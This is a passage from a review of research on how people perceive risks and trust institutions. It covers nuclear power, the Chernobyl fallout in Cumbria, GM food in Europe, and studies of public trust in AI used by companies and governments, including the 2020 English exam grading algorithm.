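| People can control the risk by skill or care | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| The risk is old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| People dread it | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Of the 30 items, people rated nuclear power the newest, least voluntary, least controllable, most dreaded and most likely to be fatal if something went wrong. Only commercial aviation scored higher for killing many people at once, and the difference was tiny.

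Some of the nine qualities tend to go together. For example, people usually think that risks they take voluntarily are also well known and controllable. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found two. The first, dread, covered risks that seem catastrophic, certain to kill and frightening at a gut level. The second, unfamiliarity, which they called "unknown risk", covered risks that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, also placed lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits under dread. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

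*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how lay people and experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and members of a civic club ranked it eighth. Experts thought nuclear power was much less risky than these groups did, but thought X-rays and surgery were more risky. The experts' ratings followed estimated annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths. None of the nine qualities of risk in the study, such as dread, predicted the experts' ratings. Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. For the League members and students, ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

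The researchers also asked how many people each technology would kill in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 2 million, an average of one immediate death every 600 years. Someone who expected 100,000 deaths and put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 would still expect an average of only 10 deaths a year. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year at the time. People who ranked nuclear power as riskier than cars must have either thought a disaster far more likely than 1 in 10,000 or cared about more than the average number of deaths.

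Many of these judgments have lasted. People's ranking of the 30 risks in 2013 had a correlation of 0.83 with the 1978 ranking (1 would mean an identical order), and nuclear power came second only to handguns. But people called 26% of the risks too high in 2013, down from 50% in 1978. Some of the technologies had become safer, and the original volunteers were unusually concerned about the environment, so it is hard to say how much attitudes changed.

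Dread and unfamiliarity describe how people see a hazard, but they leave out the people who manage it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that the public worries more than radiation experts do about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. All four expose people to radiation. The article attributes such differences partly to trust in a technology's managers and partly to how clearly people see that it benefits them. Patients having an X-ray usually trust the people who manage it and see how it benefits them.

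### Why people lose trust faster than they gain it

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that conflicts over nuclear power had more to do with distrust of the industry and government than with ignorance of the science. He described a study in which 103 students imagined living near a large nuclear plant and rated how strongly each of 45 possible news events about its management would raise or lower their trust. Bad news, such as officials hiding a safety problem, had a much stronger effect than good news, such as a year without problems. The only reassuring event with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

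Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle, and gave several reasons for it. Bad events are usually specific and visible, while safe operation gives people nothing to notice. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news, and those who distrust an organisation tend to avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

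Trust can reasonably fall faster than it rises. Suppose residents think a plant's managers are equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful managers get through a year without an accident 99% of the time, and careless ones 90% of the time. One safe year should raise the residents' estimate of the chance that the managers are careful from 50% to 52%, but an accident should lower it to 9%. It would then take 25 safe years for the estimate to get back above 50%.

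Later research suggests that people's existing opinions produce some of the asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about events involving genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news again had more effect on average. But people with clear views interpreted the events to fit those views, and since most of the British public opposed GM food, this alone would make bad news look more powerful. The asymmetry still appeared among people with intermediate views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust in the industry mattered.

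### Farmers who had reasons to doubt officials

In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The British government at first said there was no danger. In June it banned farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep for three weeks. Scientists expected the contamination to have fallen by then, but it stayed high, and the government extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The grass on the hills grew in acid, peaty soil and kept absorbing it. The last restrictions in Britain ended in 2012.

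The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their views in *Misunderstood misunderstandings* (1992). The farmers had seen officials make confident predictions that failed and give advice that ignored how hill farming works. In one trial, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral spread on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers told them hill sheep lose condition when penned, and the scientists later gave up the trial for that reason. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials said measurements pointed to Chernobyl, but later research traced about half of the caesium to older sources, including the Sellafield fire and weapons tests.

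Wynne's interviews came from one district, so they can't show how common such reasoning is. But they do show people distrusting government departments and their scientists for their poor track record, much as a plant operator loses trust in a faulty controller.

### Trust in companies and scientists

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, used survey data from 1,001 Swiss adults to test whether trust in institutions affects acceptance of gene technology only indirectly. In his model, people who trust the institutions using the technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and these two judgments determine whether they accept it. According to *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides*, a 2025 review, the institutions were researchers and food, drug and farming companies. The model fitted the data very well.

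The indirect effect in such a model is the sum of two products, one for perceived benefit and one for perceived risk. As an invented example, suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in trust raises perceived benefit by 0.6 standard deviations and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. Suppose also that a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived benefit raises acceptance by 0.7, and the same rise in perceived risk lowers it by 0.25. The total indirect effect of trust on acceptance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.52 standard deviations.

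Trust is only part of the explanation, since Siegrist found that women reported more trust than men but saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* (2023) later applied the model to genetically engineered farm animals and found that perceived benefit had the largest effect on acceptance, although perceived risk and trust were also important.

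The evidence is mixed on whether people depend more on trust when they know less about a hazard. Siegrist and the psychologist George Cvetkovich found this pattern in 2000 among 90 American students. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, did not find it when they asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 hazards. People with more confidence in the authorities saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed. The link was also modest, since a rise of one standard deviation in confidence went with a fall of about 0.16 standard deviations in perceived risk.

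The average ratings suggest that low trust and high perceived risk don't always go together. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the risk of nuclear power at 4.6 and the risk of social media at 4.4. Yet their confidence in the authorities regulating nuclear power was 3.9, compared with 2.8 for social media.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

For years, British ministers told people that beef was safe to eat despite BSE ("mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably died from a human form of it. That autumn the first shipments of American genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary soybeans and mostly unlabelled. Monsanto had engineered the GM soybeans to survive its own weedkiller, a trait that helped farmers but offered shoppers no visible benefit.

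Opposition grew over the next three years. By 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and several European governments had begun blocking new approvals, which did not resume until 2004. *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000) reports that people surveyed in the European Union's Eurobarometer of November 1999 had become more opposed to GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology, so they did not object to changing genes in general. The paper concludes that people refuse to accept the risks of a new biotechnology when they see moral problems or no real benefit.

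The Eurobarometer surveys also asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about biotechnology. People trusted consumer organisations, environmental groups and doctors far more than industry or national governments. *The "trust gap" hypothesis* (2003) combined the 1999 survey with a similar US survey and found that these differences in trust predicted a country's support for biotechnology better than knowledge did.

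BSE, which many commentators blamed for the distrust, can't have been enough on its own to turn British shoppers against GM food. Supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée from February 1996, cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers went on buying it in large numbers for about two years after the government's admission. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), a study by Claire Marris, Wynne and colleagues, offers a more plausible account of BSE's role. In discussion groups in five countries, people mentioned BSE as a typical example of how governments and companies behave. They asked who needed GM food, who would benefit and why nobody had consulted them.

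The conditions people set for trusting the regulators fit this account. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British participants particularly valued labels on GM products, public consultation, a test for GM ingredients, and making companies liable for damage. Most of these measures reduce the need for trust because they let people avoid the product, check claims about it or punish its makers, and the citizens' board in Slovic's study would also reduce that need.

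### Whether the public lacks knowledge

A rival explanation is that people fear new technologies because they don't understand them. If so, better education should bring their views closer to the experts'. Social scientists call this the deficit model. Some evidence supports it. In 1999 only about a third of Europeans correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the strongest opponents of GM food in the United States, France and Germany scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge, although they thought they knew the most.

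However, *The "trust gap" hypothesis* found only weak relationships between knowledge, education and support for biotechnology, on either side of the Atlantic. The deficit model also doesn't easily explain why people who knew little about genes supported their use in medicine. In Cumbria, the farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists needed to know. Ignorance probably explains some false beliefs about GM food, such as the one about tomatoes, but it explains much less of why some people accept the technology and others don't. Correcting those beliefs may therefore change few people's minds about the technology.

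### Whether distrust causes the dislike or follows from it

In Siegrist's model, people first trust or distrust an institution and then judge its technology. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, suggested that the order could be reversed. A shopper who finds the idea of GM food repellent may therefore think it dangerous, see no use for it and distrust the companies selling it.

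A single survey can't easily distinguish these explanations. In the invented example above, the correlation between trust and acceptance would be 0.52. Suppose instead that trust has no effect on acceptance, but both depend on a general liking for the technology, which has a correlation of 0.72 with each. The correlation between trust and acceptance would then be 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52 again. Researchers can check which model better fits the correlations among all the answers, but different models often fit about equally well.

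*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) compared the two models using three sets of British data on GM food. The results favoured the view that people's trust in regulators reflects how acceptable they find the food. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance.

In an experiment reported in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in four European countries. They then gave the consumers information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government body. Neither the information nor its source changed people's attitudes much, but their existing attitudes seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

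This is the best evidence against the institutional view, because the researchers varied the source themselves. But reading one leaflet is a weak test of an argument about years of official conduct. A person may dismiss a leaflet from industry because they dislike GM food, and dislike GM food partly because of how governments handled BSE. A dislike of nuclear power can't explain why officials' predictions in Cumbria turned out to be wrong. Trust in institutions and attitudes to a technology probably influence each other, with institutions mattering more where people have dealt with them directly. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) accepts that the importance of trust varies between hazards and groups of people, and that surveys reveal little about causes.

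### Opponents with something to lose

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that much opposition to new technology comes from people who expect to lose income, status or a way of life. American dairy farmers, for instance, campaigned against margarine in the nineteenth century. Congress taxed it in 1886, and some states required sellers to dye it pink. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making most records because it feared that recordings would replace live performers. Juma applied the same reasoning to GM crops, which threatened pesticide sales and established ways of farming.

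Such opponents often talk about safety, so a dispute over money can look like one over risk. Juma's account explains well who organises a campaign and why some harmless products face one, but it is weaker on why the public joins in, since most shoppers who avoided GM food had no farm or pesticide business to protect. They may have listened to the campaigners because they already distrusted the companies on the other side. Juma also thought people resist more when they expect a few companies to take the benefits while everyone shares the risks, which is close to the unfair division Slovic included under dread.

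### Trust in AI compared with trust in other science

Researchers have only recently begun to compare AI directly with other kinds of science. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment in spring 2024 with 1,491 people from a nationally representative US panel. Each person read three short news texts, on language, medicine and personal relationships, and was randomly assigned to read about advances either in AI or in other science. After each text, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted and understood the advance, how afraid or excited they felt, and how much they thought it could benefit humanity.

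| Subject | AI text | Other science text | How much less people trusted the AI advance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A program that detects cervical cancer from images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, not yet tested in people | 0.23 |
| Language | What the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 language models can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic companions | The role of brain chemicals in love | 1.22 |

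People trusted the AI advance less in all three subjects, but the texts also differed in other ways. The text on babies reports a discovery, and trusting it means little more than believing it. The text on chatbots for romance describes a product, which a reader may dislike even while believing it works as described. The medical texts are the most alike, since both describe ways of fighting cancer, and the gap in trust between them was by far the smallest. Men trusted the two medical advances about equally, while women trusted the AI one about 0.35 standard deviations less.

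Nikolova and Angrisani also found that differences in understanding, fear, excitement and perceived benefit statistically accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. Excitement mattered most in medicine, fear in language and perceived benefit in relationships. Understanding explained almost none of the gap in medicine and only a small part elsewhere, which is further evidence against the deficit model. But people rated their feelings and their trust at the same time, so, as with GM food, a general dislike of the advance could have influenced all the ratings.

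The experiment did not vary or ask about the organisations behind each advance, so it can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of the companies that make it. Research published in 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania comes closer because it asked Americans about the scientists themselves. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were careful enough about unintended consequences.

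## How ties to companies and governments change trust in AI

Researchers can test whether people distrust AI because of the organisations behind it by describing the same system to different people and changing only who builds or runs it. The few who have done this found that a company's involvement makes people less willing to accept a system, but that a high error rate or having no way to appeal a decision reduces acceptance more. Government involvement can raise or lower trust, depending on the agency and on people's politics.

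### Who builds the system

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants saw five pairs of systems that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, might use to decide on work visas, and chose one from each pair. Every system used an algorithm developed by the Home Office, a private company or university researchers. The systems also varied in accuracy, cost, the share of the decision left to officials, whether applicants could appeal, and whether people could find out how the algorithm worked.

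Participants then made similar choices about local parking permits. These descriptions covered what the government did with applicants' personal data instead of who developed the system. Some participants read that officials had little discretion over who got a permit, and others read that officials had a lot. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered a system's chance of being chosen.

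| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Algorithm is right 90% of the time, not 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Government keeps personal data and shares it between departments | – | −7 | −8 |
| Private company develops the algorithm, not the government | −5 | – | – |
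| University researchers develop it, not the government | −1 | – | – |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Nobody outside can find out how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

A 5-point penalty means that if two visa systems differed only in their developer, about 55% of people would choose the government's and 45% the company's. The difference between the government and the university was small enough to be due to chance, so participants seem to have objected to companies in particular rather than to outside developers in general.

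Better accuracy could make up for the penalty. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% was worth 8 points. If each percentage point of accuracy in that range was worth the same, a company's system that was right 86% of the time would be about as popular as a government system that was right 80% of the time. Giving officials a larger part in the decision did not reduce the penalty. The penalty also seems to have been about the same whether or not people liked using new technology.

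In the parking tasks, sharing data between government departments reduced support for a system more than a company's involvement did in the visa task. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a government's own conduct can make people less willing to accept a system.

The effect of a company's involvement may be larger in everyday life, where people often know who made a system but not how accurate it is. Participants in the experiment saw every feature in a table. They were also judging systems that handle visas, which mostly affect other people. Because every system used an algorithm, the experiment can't show whether distrust of companies is a reason some people prefer a human official to a machine.

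### Who uses the system

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, studied the organisation that uses a system rather than the one that builds it. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans about a police plan to use AI. The plan came from either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, and the tool either predicted where crime would happen or reviewed cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half the participants also read that the agency did not yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Everyone read that critics thought such tools might make errors and violate privacy.

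People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale (an effect size of 0.24). They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. But support for the plan itself averaged 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore trust one agency more than another without being much more supportive of its using AI.

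Responses differed by party, which the average doesn't show. Republicans trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some participants may have been reacting to the sheriff's likely party as well as to local control.

Two other results went against the researchers' predictions. They had expected people to prefer a tool that monitored the police to one that predicted crime, but on average people supported the two equally. Republicans leaned towards predicting crime and Democrats towards monitoring officers. The researchers had also expected an agency to lose support if it lacked the expertise to use its tool, but it didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge institutions by their competence. However, the agency said it hoped to have the resources in future,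 and some people may have given it credit for its openness.

The experiment did not test a plan without AI, and the sheriff might have had the same advantage with a plan to buy new patrol cars. The result therefore shows that trust in an agency extends to its use of AI, but not that AI makes the agency more important. People's attitudes to the technology also seem partly separate from their attitudes to the agency using it. On a 100-point scale, Democrats felt about 16 points colder towards the police than Republicans did, but strong Democrats supported both tools more than strong Republicans did.

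### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

People may react differently to a system they use. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The chatbot had the university's name and design, but by default it ran GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The main comparison drew on 116 people who regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT.

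| Average rating from 1 to 5 | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| How much it seemed to make things up | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The difference in trust has an effect size of about 0.7, much larger than the difference between the sheriff and the FBI. The results were the same among people who had never switched the university's chatbot to another model.

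Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because the university did not allow anyone to use the conversations to train models and processed data within the European Union. The belief that its chatbot made fewer things up is harder to justify. When Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions designed to elicit false answers to both systems, the university's gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, but it does not support the users' impression. People may have been more alert to ChatGPT's errors because it always displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, while the university showed its warning only on the login page.

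People who trusted the university more did not show a larger gap in trust between the two chatbots, as they should have if trust in the university explained the gap. Each extra point of trust in the university went with about 0.3 points more trust in each chatbot, which suggests that some people are more trusting in general. The gap also disappeared when the researchers compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT. People who choose one chatbot may already trust it, whoever provides it, and the provider may matter more to people who have two to compare.

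The researchers did not assign the chatbots at random, and they recruited some participants through the university chatbot's web page. Participants also used ChatGPT more for private purposes. The study therefore provides weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, even though its effect is larger.

### What a company can do about distrust

People may respond to how a company behaves as well as to the fact that it is a company. In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked 600 people in Singapore to rate their trust in invented AI companies (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, 2025). Each person rated 40 short descriptions, and the researchers analysed the last 27.

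A company that fully explained how its technology worked scored 1.8 points higher than one that explained nothing, and a company that gave a partial explanation scored 0.9 points higher. A company that saw how its technology could benefit society and listened to customers scored 1.5 points higher than one that did neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own rules added 0.6 points, and following national standards added 0.5. A company whose technology could handle various complex situations scored only 0.14 points higher than one whose technology worked in standard situations.

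The last result seems to conflict with the British experiment, where only cost mattered more than accuracy. But the British participants read how often the algorithm was wrong, whereas in Singapore even the least capable technology worked in standard situations. People could reasonably assume that this was all they needed, an explanation Prissé and colleagues also offer. The two studies' findings also differ on transparency, which made little difference to the British participants' choice of a permit system. The government would run and check those systems, whereas a company that explains nothing may seem to have something to hide.

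All the organisations in the Singapore study were companies, so it does not show whether an open company can earn as much trust as a university or a government department. It also tested descriptions of companies, not their real conduct. A company can easily say it listens to customers, and people who have heard such promises before may not believe it.

### How using AI affects trust in the organisation

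AI can also change how people see the organisation that uses it. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". For some participants, the question was about institutions "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Each version went to a separate sample between July 2020 and April 2021. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

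| Institution | AI not mentioned | AI mentioned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Hospitals | 4.4 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Companies | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.1 | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Mentioning AI reduced trust in three of the four institutions and slightly increased trust in government agencies, which people already trusted least. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. People may have combined their opinion of the institution with their opinion of AI. If so, mentioning AI should lower trust in institutions that people trust more than AI and raise it in those they trust less. The averages fit this idea, since the gap between the most and least trusted institutions shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.8 when the question mentioned AI.

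Part of the loss may have little to do with AI. Companies lost slightly more trust when the question mentioned implicit bias training, which aims to make staff aware of their unconscious prejudices, than when it mentioned AI. They also lost some when it mentioned smartphone apps. People may suspect the motives of a company that adopts anything new or controversial. But AI reduced trust in the police more than any of the other tools.

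When the American question mentioned AI, companies and government agencies scored almost the same, but in the British visa experiment people preferred the government to a company as the developer. The results may differ because the American question was about whether leaders do what is best for society, while the British one was about a specific task that the government already performs. Americans may also have less faith in their government than Britons have in theirs.

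Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined what happens when a government uses AI well. About 1,200 people in the UK read three texts, one each on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described how officials do the work now. Others described how AI could do it and the advantages this would bring, and some of these added a warning that the government would come to depend on AI, that people would struggle to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

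Trust in the government averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale after people read about officials, and 3.7 after they read about AI and its benefits. But reading about the benefits also made people feel less in control, raising agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" from 4.1 to 4.5. After any of the warnings, agreement rose to about 5.4 and trust in the government fell below 3.2. About two-thirds of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

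The increase in trust may have come from the promise of better service. One of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government could make "quick and good decisions", which is close to what the text about benefits had just described. No text described officials becoming equally efficient without AI, for comparison. The effect of the warnings is also hard to attribute to AI, since people would presumably lose trust in a government whose human officials made decisions that nobody could understand or challenge. The importance of appeals in the permit experiment suggests that people care about being able to challenge a decision, whoever makes it.

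### Surveys in Britain, Japan and Estonia

In a survey in Britain and Japan, people who trusted their government more were also more supportive of its use of AI, although the survey can't show which attitude causes the other. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analysed responses from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan, collected in November 2024. They rated their support for AI performing simple routine tasks and complex tasks in public administration on a scale from 1 to 5. Average support for simple tasks was 2.7 in Britain and 3.1 in Japan, and for complex tasks it was 2.2 and 2.8.

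Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, seem to have found the opposite in Estonia, where people do much of their business with the state online. In the summer of 2024, 1,058 people read about someone using a government chatbot, first to find out how to renew a passport and then to get medical help and book an appointment. Their trust in the government did not significantly predict how willing they said they would be to use such a chatbot.

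The two sets of results look more alike on a common scale. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many standard deviations support or willingness rises when trust in the government rises by one standard deviation. The last column also adjusts for people's attitudes to the technology, such as how useful they think it is.

| Country and use of AI | Without attitudes to the technology | With attitudes to the technology |
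|---|---|---|
| Britain, simple tasks | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Britain, complex tasks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Japan, simple tasks | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Japan, complex tasks | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Estonia, chatbot for information | not reported | 0.03 |
| Estonia, chatbot for services | not reported | 0.04 |

The link with trust in the government was weak everywhere once the researchers took attitudes to the technology into account. In Estonia it was positive but just too small to rule out chance, and the same was true of complex tasks in Britain. The studies therefore disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. They also asked about different things, and a person can approve of a government chatbot for other people without wanting to use it.

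People's view of the technology predicted their answers much better. Estonians who rated the information chatbot one standard deviation more useful were, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations more willing to use it. In Britain, people who believed one standard deviation more strongly that AI has many benefits were, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations more supportive of using it for simple tasks.

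Trust in institutions may still matter. In Siegrist's account of gene technology, trust affects acceptance by changing how much benefit and risk people see. If the same is true of AI, controlling for perceived benefits removes part of the effect of trust that the researchers wanted to measure. Liking AI may also lead people to think better of a government that uses it.

Trust in companies and trust in governments can have opposite effects on what people want done about AI. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulating AI, including slowing its development or banning some systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). People with high trust in government may therefore accept AI in public offices and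 also want strict rules for the companies that make it.

### The 2020 exam grades in England

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the COVID-19 pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected the predictions to be too generous, so it used a formula to adjust them. The formula gave each school a spread of grades based largely on its past results, and the teachers' rankings decided which pupil got which grade. In very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions instead.

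When the results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results could miss the top grade whatever she had achieved. Private schools gained more than most state schools, partly because they had more small classes. Pupils protested in London, some chanting against the algorithm. Four days later, the government let pupils have the higher of their teachers' grade and the formula's grade.

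Disappointing results were part of the reason for the anger. Ofqual had consulted the public on its approach in the spring, but the large protests began only when pupils saw their grades, and they faded after the government raised them. But low grades can't be the whole explanation. The formula gave about 28% of A-level entries one of the top two grades. In 2023, when officials ended the generous grading of the pandemic years, the share fell to 27%, from 36% the year before, without a similar revolt. The pupils of 2023 had sat exams, so their grades depended on their own work.

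The pupils of 2020 had good reason to object to the formula, because it judged them partly by how others at their school had done. It really did overlook what was particular to each pupil, so their objection was more than uniqueness neglect. An official who applied the same rule by hand would probably have faced the same complaint. Pupils also had little chance to get a mistake corrected, because at first schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data.

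Distrust of Ofqual seems more likely to have followed from the results than to have caused the anger, although Ofqual's conduct did not help. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert advice in the spring, but its experts would not sign the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted. Pickering and colleagues describe the episode as an example of how quickly governments may have to retreat when people think an automated system violates ideals of equality. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the formula had kept each school's grades close to its past results, as its designers intended.

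## Whether the task or the comparison explains the conflicting results

In the 2019 advice experiments, people gave an estimate of a stranger's weight more influence when it came from an algorithm than when it came from other people. In medical research published that year, students were less likely to sign up for a stress assessment when a computer would make the diagnosis. The first task was a guess about a photograph, while the second was a judgment about the student's own health. The human alternatives also differed, since the algorithm was compared with ordinary participants and the computer with a doctor. Either difference could explain why people favoured the machine in one experiment and avoided it in the other.

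### Objective and subjective tasks

In 2019, the marketing researchers Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued from experiments that people's willingness to use algorithms depends on the task. In their view, people are more willing to use them for objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, than for subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a short account of the research, they explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect algorithms to do badly at anything humans approach with feeling.

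*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Boston University, 2020) describes two tests that used Facebook advertisements. In the first, four ads offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the dating ad when the advice came from a human, but for financial advice the source made no difference. The second test compared two ads for an algorithm's dating advice. The ad claiming that objective, quantifiable data are the best guide to choosing a partner drew more clicks than the ad without that claim. Both ads offered dating advice from an algorithm, so the difference must have come from how people saw the task.

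The project included two field studies with over 56,000 people and four online experiments with over 1,400. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used an algorithm more for subjective tasks when it seemed more human in its emotions. Clicks on the Facebook ads may show only curiosity, though, and Facebook's software helps decide who sees each ad, so the people who saw different versions may not have been alike. With the financial ads, making the task objective removed people's aversion to the algorithm but didn't make them prefer it.

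The dating result seems to conflict with one from 2019, when people predicting how someone would rate a possible date gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. Castelo and colleagues suggest that Logg and colleagues found that people favored algorithms because their participants were judging on other people's behalf, while people in much of the research that found aversion were deciding for themselves. That explanation fits the two dating studies, but the studies also differed in who gave the human advice. Someone who advertises dating advice presumably has some skill at it, whereas the human advice in the 2019 experiment came from 48 ordinary people.

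### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose a different account of the task's role, the capability–personalization framework. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, people prefer a human. The second condition is close to the uniqueness neglect found in medicine.

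To test this, Qin and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis that combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 people. The studies compared responses to AI with responses to humans across 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much the task needed personal treatment. The researchers then sorted the results into four cells.

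The table gives an example and the average effect for each cell, leaving out eight extreme results. A positive d means people favoured AI.

| Does AI seem more capable than humans? | Does the task need personal treatment? | Example | Average effect (d) | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forecasting a product's sales | 0.27 | 46 |
| Yes | Yes | Recommending films | −0.43 | 14 |
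| No | Yes | Giving therapy | −0.36 | 53 |
| No | No | Running an experiment with volunteers | −0.47 | 35 |

Most of the examples come from MIT Sloan. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists therapy among the tasks where people want someone who recognises their circumstances. Many people probably also think humans are better at therapy.

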